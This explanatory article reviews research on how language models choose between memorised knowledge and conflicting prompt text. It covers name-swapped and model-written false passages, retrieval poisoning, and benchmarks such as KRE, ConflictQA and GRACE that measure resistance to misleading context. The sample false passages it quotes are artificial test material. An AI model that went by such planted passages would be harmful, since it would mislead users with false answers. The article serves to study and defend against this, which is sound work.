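# Memory against a misleading prompt: how language models choose between what they learned and what they are told, and how factual robustness is measured

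## Two sources for one answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it and repeats the process. When the text ends in a question, the continuation is the answer. That answer can draw on what the model learned in training or on other text in the prompt, such as a web page, a pasted document or a remark by the user. The two sources usually agree. Since about 2021, researchers have been building cases in which they disagree, to find out which source a model follows and whether it picks the right one.

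*Memory* is what a model learned in training and can use to answer a question without help. Most papers call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights. *Context* is text in the prompt, other than the question, that is relevant to the answer. A *conflict* occurs when memory and context support different answers to the same question.

### What the weights hold and what the prompt changes

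Training shows the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Enough sentences about Hungary mention Budapest that the trained model assigns Budapest most of the probability after the words "The capital of Hungary is". But nobody can look up an entry for Hungary in the weights. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes an experiment on the MLP layers, where earlier work had located most factual knowledge. Augenstein's group could remove most of the neurons in these layers without changing the predictions much. They guess that other weights also hold a good deal of this knowledge.

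Once training ends the weights stay as they are. A prompt works on the other side of the calculation. The probability of an answer *a* made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ is a product:

P(*a* | prompt) = P(*a*₁ | prompt) × P(*a*₂ | prompt, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | prompt, *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁)

Every factor has the whole prompt behind the bar. Add one sentence to the prompt and every factor can change, so an answer the model would almost never give to the bare question can become the likeliest one. (Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, do much of this work.)

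Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured the shift by putting a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" before the question and comparing the probabilities of Warsaw and London. They tested 47,299 combinations of country and wrong capital on 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time. Without the false statement, every model with at least 1.4 billion parameters got at least 85% of the capitals right.

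Software, rather than the user, usually puts such sentences into the prompt. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system fetches documents from the web or a company's files and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Operators do this because facts change and retraining is expensive. For example, Argentina were football's world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model that finished training in 2025 learned that Argentina are the champions, but a search engine can add a report of Spain's win to its prompt. Retrieval is therefore useful in the same cases where it produces a conflict. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), calls conflicts inevitable in such systems and traces them to two causes. Either the documents are more recent than the model's memory, or someone has put false material into them.

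*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's memory conflicts with real search results. It took about 1,000 questions from four standard collections and fetched ten passages for each with Google Search. Roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model of that year, 19.2% of the questions produced a conflict. In those conflicts, memory was right 47.4% of the time and the retrieved text 52.6%. These shares add up to 100%, so the count seems to leave out questions on which both were wrong.

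Augenstein's group compared real fact-checking evidence with the synthetic datasets that most experiments use and found, by contrast, that conflicts were rare in the real evidence. The two findings probably disagree less than they seem to, since Wang and colleagues measured whether the model's answer changed once it had the documents, and answering trivia questions is a different task from checking claims. But Augenstein's group is right to warn that a laboratory test made up entirely of conflicts cannot measure how often a user will meet one.

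### One question, two passages

If the prompt contains only the question "What is the capital of Poland?", the model's reply, "Warsaw", is its *closed-book answer*. Experimenters use this answer to test the model's memory.

If the prompt also includes a correct passage, such as "Poland's president, parliament and government all sit in Warsaw, the capital," the model answers Warsaw again, and the answer doesn't reveal whether it came from the weights or from the passage. Replacing "Warsaw" with "Kraków" in the passage makes the two sources support different answers.

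| Reply when the passage has Kraków | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Warsaw | keeps to memory |
| Kraków | follows the context |
| Gdańsk | gives another answer |
| "The information is insufficient" | abstains |

If the closed-book answer had been Kraków, the correct passage would create the conflict, and the model should follow it. The KRE benchmark of Ying and colleagues scores the two cases separately. Vulnerable robustness measures how well a model resists a false passage, and resilient robustness measures how well it accepts a correct one.

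The lower two rows of the table are easy to neglect, but they matter a lot. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a test called GRACE in which the context is a set of short facts from the database Wikidata. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a context containing the wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B still gave the right answer only 12% of the time. It gave a wrong answer in about 20% of cases and abstained in the remaining two thirds or so. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B kept the right answer even less often, 8.2% of the time, and mostly did not abstain. Over all the questions with a wrong context, its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by more than 60 percentage points, against fewer than 20 for Llama. The two models look much alike if judged only by how often they kept to memory, though a user would find them very different.

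### Why neither source should always win

The rule "always follow the document" works in the World Cup example but fails when the document is unreliable. Pham Van and Tran open their paper with a search engine that told its users in May 2024 to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Both answers followed pages the system had retrieved, the first a joke in a forum and the second a satirical article.

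A model that always kept to memory would have avoided the glue, but it would go on naming Argentina as champions after another team had won. It would also fail when the user is entitled to set the facts. Suppose a teacher writes that, for this exercise, a week has ten days, and asks how many days there are in three weeks. The correct answer is 30, even though three real weeks have 21 days. Some researchers design whole tests around this kind of case. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the familiar names, dates and numbers in documents with fictitious ones but keeps the question and the chain of reasoning the same, so that a model has to reason from the document. *FIDES* (2026), which proposes a method for making models more faithful to retrieved text, goes further. It edits passages until they contradict well-known facts and counts the answer in the edited passage as correct. A test of resistance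 to misinformation would count the same answer as wrong. A percentage for "following the context" can therefore be interpreted only if one knows whether the experimenter wanted the model to follow it.

Pham Van and Tran turn the case against fixed rules into a small piece of mathematics. Score a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Let π be the share of contexts that are right, among those that give an answer at all. Any rule that ignores π has an expected score of

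S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

where S(1) is its score when every context is right and S(0) its score when every context is wrong. That is a straight line in π. "Always follow the context" scores 2π − 1, which comes to +0.8 if 90% of the documents are right and −0.4 if only 30% are. If memory is right on 60% of the questions, "always keep to memory" scores a flat +0.2. The lines cross at π = 0.6, and someone who knows which side of the crossing they are on does better than either rule.

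For a single conflict, the same reasoning gives Bayes' rule in its odds form. The odds that the context rather than memory is right equal the odds for conflicts in general in that setting, multiplied by how strongly the evidence in this case favours the context. If a company's documents are right in three out of four conflicts with memory, the odds start at 3 to 1. If a document like this one is six times more likely to appear when memory is right than when the document is right, perhaps because it is undated and contradicts something the model recalls every time, the odds become 3 to 6, and the model should answer from memory. Where no answer has a better than even chance of being right, the scoring favours abstaining.

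The theorem is close to a truism, since extra information about the documents can't hurt a decision-maker who uses it well. It doesn't rule out a fixed rule that uses the evidence so well that it loses little anywhere. The argument is persuasive because Pham Van and Tran could not find one. They ran thirteen existing methods on GRACE and scored them as percent right minus percent wrong. With Qwen, the methods that follow the context, or leave the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 when the context was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Two methods that start from memory scored −8 and −2 on wrong contexts, but only 40 and 1 on right ones.

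Two years earlier, Xu and colleagues had similarly criticized proposed remedies for each assuming only one of the two causes of conflict. Some remedies train the model to follow the document, while others train it to discount the document.

### Misleading, irrelevant and contradictory text

Context is *misleading* when it points to a wrong answer, even if the context is true. The true statement "Kraków was for centuries the seat of the Polish kings", for example, points a careless reader to the wrong city. *Irrelevant* context, such as a paragraph on Polish coal mining, points to no answer at all. Another survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), separates it from untruthful context because extra details can distract a model, more so when their subject is close to that of the question. An error after an irrelevant passage is a sign of distraction, but after a misleading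 passage the model may have understood the text and adopted its answer.

Documents can also contradict each other, and often do. Xu and colleagues call this inter-context conflict, to distinguish it from the context-memory conflict described so far. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) sent about 1,500 unambiguous questions to Google and paid people to read the top results. For a quarter of the questions, the results supported more than one answer. This figure does not measure how often documents contradict a model's memory, because a model with no memory of the subject would face the same difficulty.

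The remaining type in the survey is intra-memory conflict, in which the contradiction lies in the model's weights. The training data contained inconsistent statements, and the model gives different answers to a question and a paraphrase of it. This type involves no document, but it is relevant here because it undermines the standard way of testing memory.

### The recipe, and its weak point

Nearly all the experiments follow one procedure. The experimenter asks the model a question without context, records this closed-book answer, then asks again with context and compares the two answers. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) calls these stages knowledge probing and knowledge injection, and uses them to test whether models can both repeat a new fact and reason from it. *RAG-Stress* (2026) keeps only the questions a model initially answered correctly, changes one assertion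 in the retrieved evidence, and counts how often the model adopts the false answer.

Results can be misleading if researchers don't also ask each question without the misleading prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models almost never kept to memory when a prompt named the wrong author for a book. But all the GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, scored zero on the closed-book version of the questions, so they had no memory for the prompt to override. Because each model has learned different things, the questions that create a real conflict also differ from model to model, and Xu and colleagues advise selecting them afresh for each one.

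Pham Van and Tran also check whether the model can find the answer in the context when told to use nothing else. Without this check, a model that misread the passage may be mistaken for one that resisted it.

All of this treats the closed-book answer as a sign of what the model has learned, but the sign is imperfect, most obviously because the model may be guessing. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and that it has learned 600 of the answers and guesses the rest. It will get about 700 right, 100 of them by luck. If adding a passage merely reshuffles the guesses, about 75 of the lucky answers will turn wrong, and the experimenter will record that the passage overturned more than a tenth of what the model had learned, when it changed only guesses.

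A closed-book test can also miss facts that a model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and define knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They computed the score from the model's output probabilities, and again from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Over about 1,700 questions and three open models, the internal score showed on average 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score, with gaps ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. An ordinary closed-book test would classify those facts as unknown. If a document then supplied the answer and the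 model gave it, an evaluator relying on that test would attribute the answer entirely to the document.

The wording of a query also affects the results. The *Knowledge Boundary* survey separates facts that a model gives under every phrasing tested from facts that it gives only under some, and a single question can't distinguish the two. Wording affects the comparison stage too. When Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and changed only the query, from a question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of …", the share of memorised answers from one 14-billion-parameter model shifted by 95 percentage points.

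## Swapped names and fluent false passages: two early experiments with opposite results

Two early experiments on these conflicts came to opposite conclusions. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) changed one name in a passage, much as Kraków replaced Warsaw above, and found that models often still gave the answer they had learned. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had a language model write a whole passage supporting a contrary answer, and found that models nearly always gave the passage's answer. (The second paper appeared at a conference in 2024, so later work often gives it that date.) The models and percentages in both experiments are long out of date, but the reasons for the gap still matter because researchers still build conflicts in these two ways.

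### Changing one name

In 2021, a question-answering system typically had a retriever, which picked a passage out of a large collection, and a reader, which produced an answer from it. The reader that Longpre and colleagues studied most was T5, a text-generating model from Google. They trained it further on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Each training question came with only the passage that the retriever had ranked highest, whether or not it contained the answer. For the test, they bypassed the retriever and gave the reader either a passage known to contain the answer or an altered copy of that passage.

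Software altered the passages by finding questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replacing every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset. In one altered passage about the First World War, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in that war, the model still answered Germany.

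To score the results, Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. Let *p*ₒ be the share of these on which it gives the original answer after the swap, and *p*ₛ the share on which it gives the substitute. The *memorization ratio* is

M = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ).

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, quote the main result as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes. That makes M = 17 / 64, or about 27%. M leaves out the other 36% of replies, which were neither the original answer nor the substitute. It would be the same for a model that gave the original answer 1.7% of the time, the substitute 4.7%, and nonsense in every other case.

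Longpre and colleagues read 40 of those other replies. In almost half, the model had made up an answer that appeared nowhere in the passage. Eight were alternative wordings of the original or the substitute ("the astros" for the Houston Astros) that the strict string comparison had rejected. Changing a name often made the model stop giving an answer it had previously found, without making it give the new one.

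The ratio was 29.5% on questions from T5's own training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in that set. This gap may not mean that models trust the passage more on unfamiliar questions, because the lower figure is probably partly due to the model having no remembered answer to give. The experiment had no closed-book stage to check for one, so a question could enter the sample just because the model had read the original passage well.

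On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. It was highest for absurd edits. When the software put a name where a number or date belonged, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time, which most users would call the right decision.

### What the readers had learned to expect

The same paper contains good evidence that this reliance on memorized answers came largely from training. When Longpre and colleagues trained some reader models on passages that always contained the answer, the memorization ratio fell almost to zero. The ratio was also negligible for RoBERTa, which they trained in the same way to select a span of the passage as its answer, so it could not output anything absent from the text. Adding name-swapped passages to T5's training data, with the substitute name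 as the correct answer, reduced the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

Chen and colleagues objected that real systems rarely rely on one passage. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based reader that can take in a hundred passages at once, and swapped the answer in all of them. The ratio fell to 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

On Natural Questions, the number of passages the reader saw in training made the difference. When Chen and colleagues took the reader trained on a hundred passages and showed it only one, the ratio was 1.5%, even lower than when it saw all hundred. A reader trained on one passage and shown one scored 14.1%. On TriviaQA the number of passages in the prompt mattered too. The ratio there was 34.8% for the reader trained on one passage, 13.3% for the reader trained on a hundred and shown one, and 8.5% when that reader saw all hundred. Training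 probably had this effect because a single retrieved passage contained the right answer only 48.5% of the time, while a set of a hundred contained it 88.7% of the time. A reader trained on passages that lack the answer to about half the questions is rewarded for answering from memory.

The reader relied on memory again once the passages contradicted each other. On Natural Questions, it gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25% when the name was swapped in a random half of the passages that mentioned the answer. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. Swapping the name in a random quarter of the passages changed about 8% of the answers, while swapping it in the quarter that the retriever or the reader weighted most heavily changed about 30%.

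### Writing the whole passage

Xie and colleagues suspected that name-swapping produced text too clumsy to believe. They also wanted to know what each model remembered before they contradicted it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They took the model's closed-book answer and had it add a paragraph of reasons. ChatGPT, for instance, named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal* and described his career. If a model said it did not know, they discarded the question.
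2. They chose a contrary answer. Where the model had been right, this was a wrong answer of the same type; where it had been wrong, as here, it was the true one, Otto Preminger. ChatGPT then wrote a passage to support it, under instructions to invent whatever it needed and make the result as realistic as possible.
3. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, checked that each of the two passages supported its own answer. On 200 examples that people also judged, it was 99% accurate.
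4. They showed the original model its own paragraph of reasons and asked again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question.

The last step should remove answers that the model doesn't really hold. It removed few on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about people, places and works, where ChatGPT changed its answer in 4.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 3.9%. These low rates are limited evidence that the models held the remaining answers, because models that accept almost any passage they are shown will also accept their own, including one they have just made up to go with a guess.

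After all the checks, 9,544 PopQA questions remained for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model. A second source, StrategyQA, supplied true-or-false questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether an NBA game would fit inside the Six-Day War. Xie and colleagues released the collection as ConflictQA, with a subset for each of the eight models they tested. None of the eight received extra training or worked examples. Each picked from three options: its own earlier answer, the contrary answer, or "Uncertain".

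When one contrary passage was the only evidence, the models mostly chose its answer. The exact figures that Xie and colleagues tabulate are for two contrary passages and none supporting the model's remembered answer. On PopQA, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4, and it ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% across the eight models. It was usually low on StrategyQA too, though the two Vicuna models gave the remembered answer in 32% and 45% of the cases where they chose either that answer or the passages' answer. Llama2-7B was usually confident when it followed a lone passage. In a sample of 1,000 questions where it had done so, it gave the chosen answer a probability of at least 95% in 91.3% of them.

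Xie and colleagues concluded that disinformation easily deceives language models. That is only part of what they measured. Before the filtering, ChatGPT's closed-book answers on PopQA were right 44.6% of the time and wrong 44.4%, and GPT-4's were right 50.8% and wrong 48.7%. Since the contrary passage for a wrong memory argues for the truth, a large share of the passages that the models followed were correcting them. A model that drops Ransohoff for Preminger has done well, and the memorization ratio counts this the same as a model that drops Paris for Néma. (In one of the false passages, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France.)

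### Was it the clumsy text?

Xie and colleagues proposed the usual explanation for the opposite results, which is that swapping a name leaves the surrounding text unchanged, so the passage can contradict itself. In their example, a sentence makes London the capital of the USA but still lists the Washington Monument among its landmarks, and ChatGPT answered Washington. On this account, the model is more likely to follow a passage written from scratch because it has no such leftovers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which sorts such experiments into three situations, also attributes the gap to coherence. However, it misreports the earlier result, saying that models ignored the document 47% of the time, when 47% is the share of answers that gave the substitute name.

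The best evidence for this explanation comes from Xie and colleagues, who tried both kinds of text on the same models. The models tended to keep their remembered answers when the text had swapped names, the larger ones more so, but switched to the text's answers when it was a written passage. Their training was the same in both conditions, so the text must have caused the difference.

It is harder to say whether coherence caused the difference. The swapped text was the model's own paragraph of reasons with a name changed, while the written text argued for the contrary answer. The passage about Néma cites the French government's website, puts the royal palace in the town, and ends by saying there is no doubt about it. A model might adopt a claim more readily from a passage that repeats and defends it than from one that mentions it in passing, even if both are fully coherent.

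The written passages also contained giveaways. One was a fluent argument that selfies are more dangerous than the plague, supported by figures of 259 deaths from selfies and 200 million from the plague. It passed all the checks, although its own figures refute it.

Human judgements of the swapped text don't settle the matter either. Longpre and colleagues had graders check 80 to 100 examples of each kind, and the graders accepted 84% of the ordinary swaps as fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. But they judged whether the new name fitted grammatically, so a passage that put the Washington Monument in London could still pass.

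A stronger objection is that some models do follow clumsy swaps. The most direct test, in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), took 21,188 items in Natural Questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly without context and swapped the names as Longpre and colleagues had. Before each question came 16 worked examples in which the substitute was the correct answer. GPT-3 gave the substitute 85.4% of the time and its remembered answer 4.5%. Among other versions of GPT-3, the one with 175 billion parameters gave the substitute more often than the one with 6.7 billion (57.9% against 40.0%) and the remembered answer less often, the reverse of the trend with T5.

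| Model | Contrary text in the prompt | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on one retrieved passage (Longpre and colleagues) | one passage, name swapped | 27% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder trained on one passage (Chen and colleagues) | one passage, name swapped | 14.1% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder trained on 100 passages (Chen and colleagues) | one passage, name swapped | 1.5% |
| GPT-3 with 16 worked examples (*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*) | one passage, name swapped | 5.0% |
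| ChatGPT, no examples (Xie and colleagues) | two passages, written from scratch | 3.7% |
| GPT-4, no examples (Xie and colleagues) | two passages, written from scratch | 8.9% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the first four use Natural Questions and the last two use PopQA. Also, models that choose among three options can't produce the stray replies that made up 36% of T5's output. Still, two of the four rows with swapped names have values as low as those in the rows with fluent text.

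The early readers may also have been unable to detect that a passage was odd. Chen and colleagues rewrote passages so that, for example, the 1995 Buffalo Bills did *not* win their division. When they negated every such sentence, the reader still gave the original answer 75% of the time from one passage and 71% from a hundred. A reader that misses "did not" is unlikely to detect that a monument is in the wrong city. More likely, the leftover words worked as a cue, because "Washington Monument" makes "Washington" a likelier continuation whether or not the model detects anything odd.

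A passage's coherence, or something that goes with it, seems to matter when a model has to weigh the passage against its own knowledge. Xie and colleagues put the chat models in this position by telling them to use both. Coherence matters much less once training or worked examples have taught a model to copy from the passage. The 2021 T5 model had learned that the passage often didn't contain the answer.

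### When the prompt has both sides

When Xie and colleagues next put the model's own paragraph of reasons into the prompt beside the contrary passage, GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA rose from 8.9% to 65.4%. They call this *confirmation bias*, after the human habit of favouring evidence that agrees with what one already believes. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) reports the same tendency in retrieval-augmented models, and Chen and colleagues' results with half-swapped passages are consistent with it.

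The jump alone proves little, because a model with no memory would always follow a lone contrary passage but would end up near 50% once a second passage disagreed with it. Only the excess over 50% can count as bias. Two of the eight models, ChatGPT (43.0%) and Vicuna-7B (45.9%), had none, and three others scored between 51% and 57%.

The order of the passages had a larger effect on some models than their memories did:

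| Memorization ratio on PopQA | Model's own paragraph first | Contrary passage first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| PaLM2 | 38.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 33.3% | 82.8% |

Llama2-7B favoured whichever passage came last, although its score of 58.4% with the order randomised looks like a mild preference for memory. GPT-4 was the only one of the four models that favoured its own answer in both positions.

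A better argument for bias comes from an experiment in which Xie and colleagues cut one of the two passages given to ChatGPT down to its bare answer. Cutting the contrary passage reduced ChatGPT's choice of the contrary answer from 56.7% to 18.8%. Cutting the model's own paragraph barely changed its choice of the remembered answer, which went from 42.7% to 43.9%, so the remembered answer did not need a supporting argument as the contrary one did.

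Whether this preference for memory is a fault depends on how reliable the memory is. If a model independently recalls Paris, and one passage supports Paris while another supports Néma, the memory is a legitimate reason to answer Paris. GPT-4's ratio reached 80% for the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, where its memory is probably most reliable. The same preference does harm when the memory is wrong, as with Ransohoff, and the ratio counts both cases together.

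The number of passages on each side also mattered. ChatGPT's ratio was 30.0% with two contrary passages and one supporting passage, and 86.2% with two supporting passages and one contrary passage. GPT-4 was less easily swayed, with a ratio of 50.3% when most of the passages were contrary. Splitting a passage into separate facts also had an effect. On StrategyQA, Xie and colleagues split the passage that ChatGPT had preferred and left the other whole, and ChatGPT switched to the whole passage in 38.2% of the examples.

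### ConflictBank: more conflicts, of more kinds

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the written-passage method at a much larger scale, with 7,453,853 pairs of a claim and a supporting passage and 553,117 questions. They altered facts from Wikidata and had Llama-3-70B write the passages in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news story. Besides plain misinformation, they included *temporal* conflicts, in which the claim has a future date (Elon Musk runs Google in 2035), and *semantic* conflicts, in which the claim is about someone else with the same name. Neither strictly contradicts what the model learned, since the claim and the learned fact could both be true.

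In tests on twelve open models, Su and colleagues found the same two patterns as Xie and colleagues. Every model's memorization ratio was below 50% when the prompt contained only the contrary passage and above 50% when it also contained a supporting passage. Models relied on memory less often against the temporal and semantic passages than against misinformation. When the prompt contained both contrary and supporting passages, larger models in a family followed the contrary passage more. In the Llama2 series, the ratio fell by about 5 points from 7 to 13 billion parameters and by another 6 at 70 billion. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite effect of size with T5, so neither trend holds for all models.

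Su and colleagues also tested conflicts within what models had learned, by continuing to train several models on text in which a third of the material contradicted the rest. Mistral-7B's rate of original answers fell by 37.6% when questions were asked without a supporting passage. When the prompt included the original supporting passage, the models gave the original answer as often as before, however much contradictory text they had trained on.

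## The KRE benchmark: resisting false text and accepting true text

In *Intuitive or Dependent?*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2024) built the KRE (Knowledge Robustness Evaluation) benchmark, which separates keeping to a right memory from keeping to a wrong one, two cases that the memorization ratio counts together. They first posted the work in 2023, and the models they tested are long superseded. The scores are still worth examining because later tests use the same split, and some use the same questions.

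### Building the questions

KRE contains 11,684 multiple-choice questions from four existing collections.

| Source | Questions | Options | Subject | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2.0 | 5,924 | 4 | facts in a Wikipedia paragraph | the true paragraph, rewritten |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 4 | facts that take several steps to find | the true paragraph, rewritten |
| e-CARE | 2,122 | 2 | likely causes and effects | a short explanation, newly written |
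| ECQA | 1,221 | 5 | everyday commonsense | a short explanation, newly written |

Each question has a right answer and a false answer, with a passage supporting each answer. Ying and colleagues picked the false answer at random from the question's wrong options. SQuAD and MuSiQue have no answer options, so ChatGPT generated three wrong answers for each of their questions. The true passages came with the collections, and ChatGPT generated the false ones.

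For SQuAD and MuSiQue, the researchers then told ChatGPT to change everything related to the right answer in the true paragraph and leave the rest alone. In a paragraph on the Normans, "10th and 11th centuries" became "8th and 9th centuries", and a later mention of the 10th century changed to match. For the commonsense questions, ChatGPT wrote a brief justification of the false answer. For example, when asked to explain why one would find a hamburger at "pizza", it wrote that pizza places often have hamburgers on the menu.

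KRE therefore mixes the two methods that gave opposite results in the early experiments. It uses edited text for 71% of the questions and text written from scratch for the rest. The edits are smoother than the 2021 name swaps, but they leave the same kind of clue. In the altered paragraph, the Norman leader Rollo still swears loyalty to Charles III of West Francia, a king of the early 10th century.

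Four researchers checked 100 false passages from each collection and rated more than 98% of them at least somewhat misleading. They separately checked 100 sets of options and in 98% of cases couldn't pick out the right answer from the options alone, so the invented answers were plausible.

Some bad items still got through. One that Ying and colleagues print as an example asks how many people work at the university connected with Mark F. Green. The right answer is 11,900. The supposedly false passage states that Green graduated from the University of Oklahoma and that the university employs 11,900 people. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, had answered correctly before it was shown the passage. It then replied that the passage didn't give the number and chose 8,200, which isn't in the text. KRE counts this as a failure to resist false text.

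Each prompt begins with an instruction. Ying and colleagues drafted instructions and had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude rephrase some of them, which gave 24 candidates. Twelve contain only a request for an answer, and the other twelve add a hint that the passage may be wrong or that the model should rely on facts. All 24 allow the reply "None". The researchers tested the candidates on a small sample and used the one that gave each model its best score.

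### The known set, the unknown set and three scores

Ying, Cao and colleagues (2023) divide the questions into a *known set*, D⁺, which the model answered correctly in a closed-book test, and an *unknown set*, D⁻. In the first version of the paper, they specify that the unknown set includes questions the model answered incorrectly or with an invalid reply.

On the known set the model then sees the false passage, c⁻, and on the unknown set the true one, c⁺. If f(x, c) is the model's answer to question x with passage c, and a is the right answer, the scores are

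VR = (number of x in D⁺ with f(x, c⁻) = a) / |D⁺|

RR = (number of x in D⁻ with f(x, c⁺) = a) / |D⁻|

FR = (VR + RR) / 2

*Vulnerable robustness* (VR) is the share of known answers that the model still gives when shown a false passage. *Resilient robustness* (RR) is the share of unknown answers that it gets right when shown a true passage. *Factual robustness* (FR) is the average of the two.

One question is how long Western Europe controlled Cyprus, with the options 200, 380, 500 and 600 years, of which 380 is correct. If a model picks 380 without a passage, it then receives one stating that Western European domination lasted 500 years, and it adds to VR only if it still answers 380. If it picks 200 without a passage, it receives the original one, which gives the figure as 380 years, and it adds to RR if it switches to 380.

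Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without help. With false passages it still gets 240 of those 600 right, so its VR is 40%. With true passages it gets 300 of the other 400 right, so its RR is 75%. Its FR is 57.5%, but its overall accuracy in the second stage is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%. The two figures differ because FR gives both sets of questions equal weight, regardless of size.

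### Seven models of 2023

Ying and colleagues ran ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B on all of KRE and five other models on a subset. Their main table gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | VR | RR | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 | 88 | 69 |
| Bard | 54 | 68 | 61 |
| ChatGPT | 32 | 79 | 56 |
| Claude | 34 | 57 | 45 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 24 | 62 | 39 |
| Vicuna-13B | 25 | 48 | 36 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 21 | 20 |

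Bard resisted false passages best but still lost nearly half of its known answers to them. All seven models had a higher RR than VR, and Ying and colleagues concluded that models are better at using correct text than at withstanding incorrect text. They made resistance to false text the priority for future work.

Some of the reported scores seem to be wrong. GPT-4's RR is 88 in the main table but 81 in the appendix and in the chart that compares its behaviour with and without an assigned role. In that chart, 88 is its score when the assigned role is to rely only on the passage, so someone probably copied the wrong figure into the main table. With an RR of 81, GPT-4's FR falls to about 66, which is still the highest. LLaMA-2's FR of 39 is inconsistent with its other two scores, 24 and 62, which average 43. Using 43 would not change its rank.

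The table also lists a VR of 32 for ChatGPT, which can't be an average of its scores on the four parts of the full dataset, because those ranged from 35 to 59. The table probably shows its score on the subset, with questions or prompts that suited it less well. So a gap of a few points between two models in this table doesn't mean much.

### Warnings and worked examples

The cheapest defence against false text is to warn the model about it. Ying and colleagues compared the best instruction without a hint and the best with one, and counted two kinds of failure:

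| | False answers, known set | Invalid replies, both sets |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no hint | 3,902 | 637 |
| ChatGPT, hint | 3,638 | 892 |
| Vicuna-13B, no hint | 2,496 | 267 |
| Vicuna-13B, hint | 2,216 | 1,035 |

ChatGPT's closed-book scores imply a known set of about 7,340 questions. On that estimate, the hint lowered the share on which it adopted the false answer from roughly 53% to 50%. Vicuna's share fell from 58% to 51%. But invalid replies, such as "I don't know", rose from 5.5% to 7.6% of all replies for ChatGPT and from 2.3% to 8.9% for Vicuna, and overall robustness hardly changed.

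Part of ChatGPT's increase may come from the wording. Its hinted instruction told it to answer "None" unless it could answer confidently from factual information, a stricter condition than in its plain instruction. Vicuna's two instructions offered "None" in identical words, so the hint itself must have produced Vicuna's extra invalid replies. FR counts "I don't know" the same as a false answer, though a user may not consider them equivalent.

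Warnings work much better in a test from November 2026. Lai and Huang (*FutureBench*, 2026) wrote a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each of 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each model, they separated the questions it could already answer from those it couldn't. Even in the ordinary prompt, they told models that the passage might be incorrect. In a stronger prompt, they added that it might be deliberately misleading and that the model's own knowledge took precedence.

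They tested this on five models, the newest of them GPT-5.1 from November 2025, using events from before the models' training ended. On known questions, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 33.1% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 12.9% with the stronger one. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the most easily misled of the five, the figures were 74.1% and 53.5%. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

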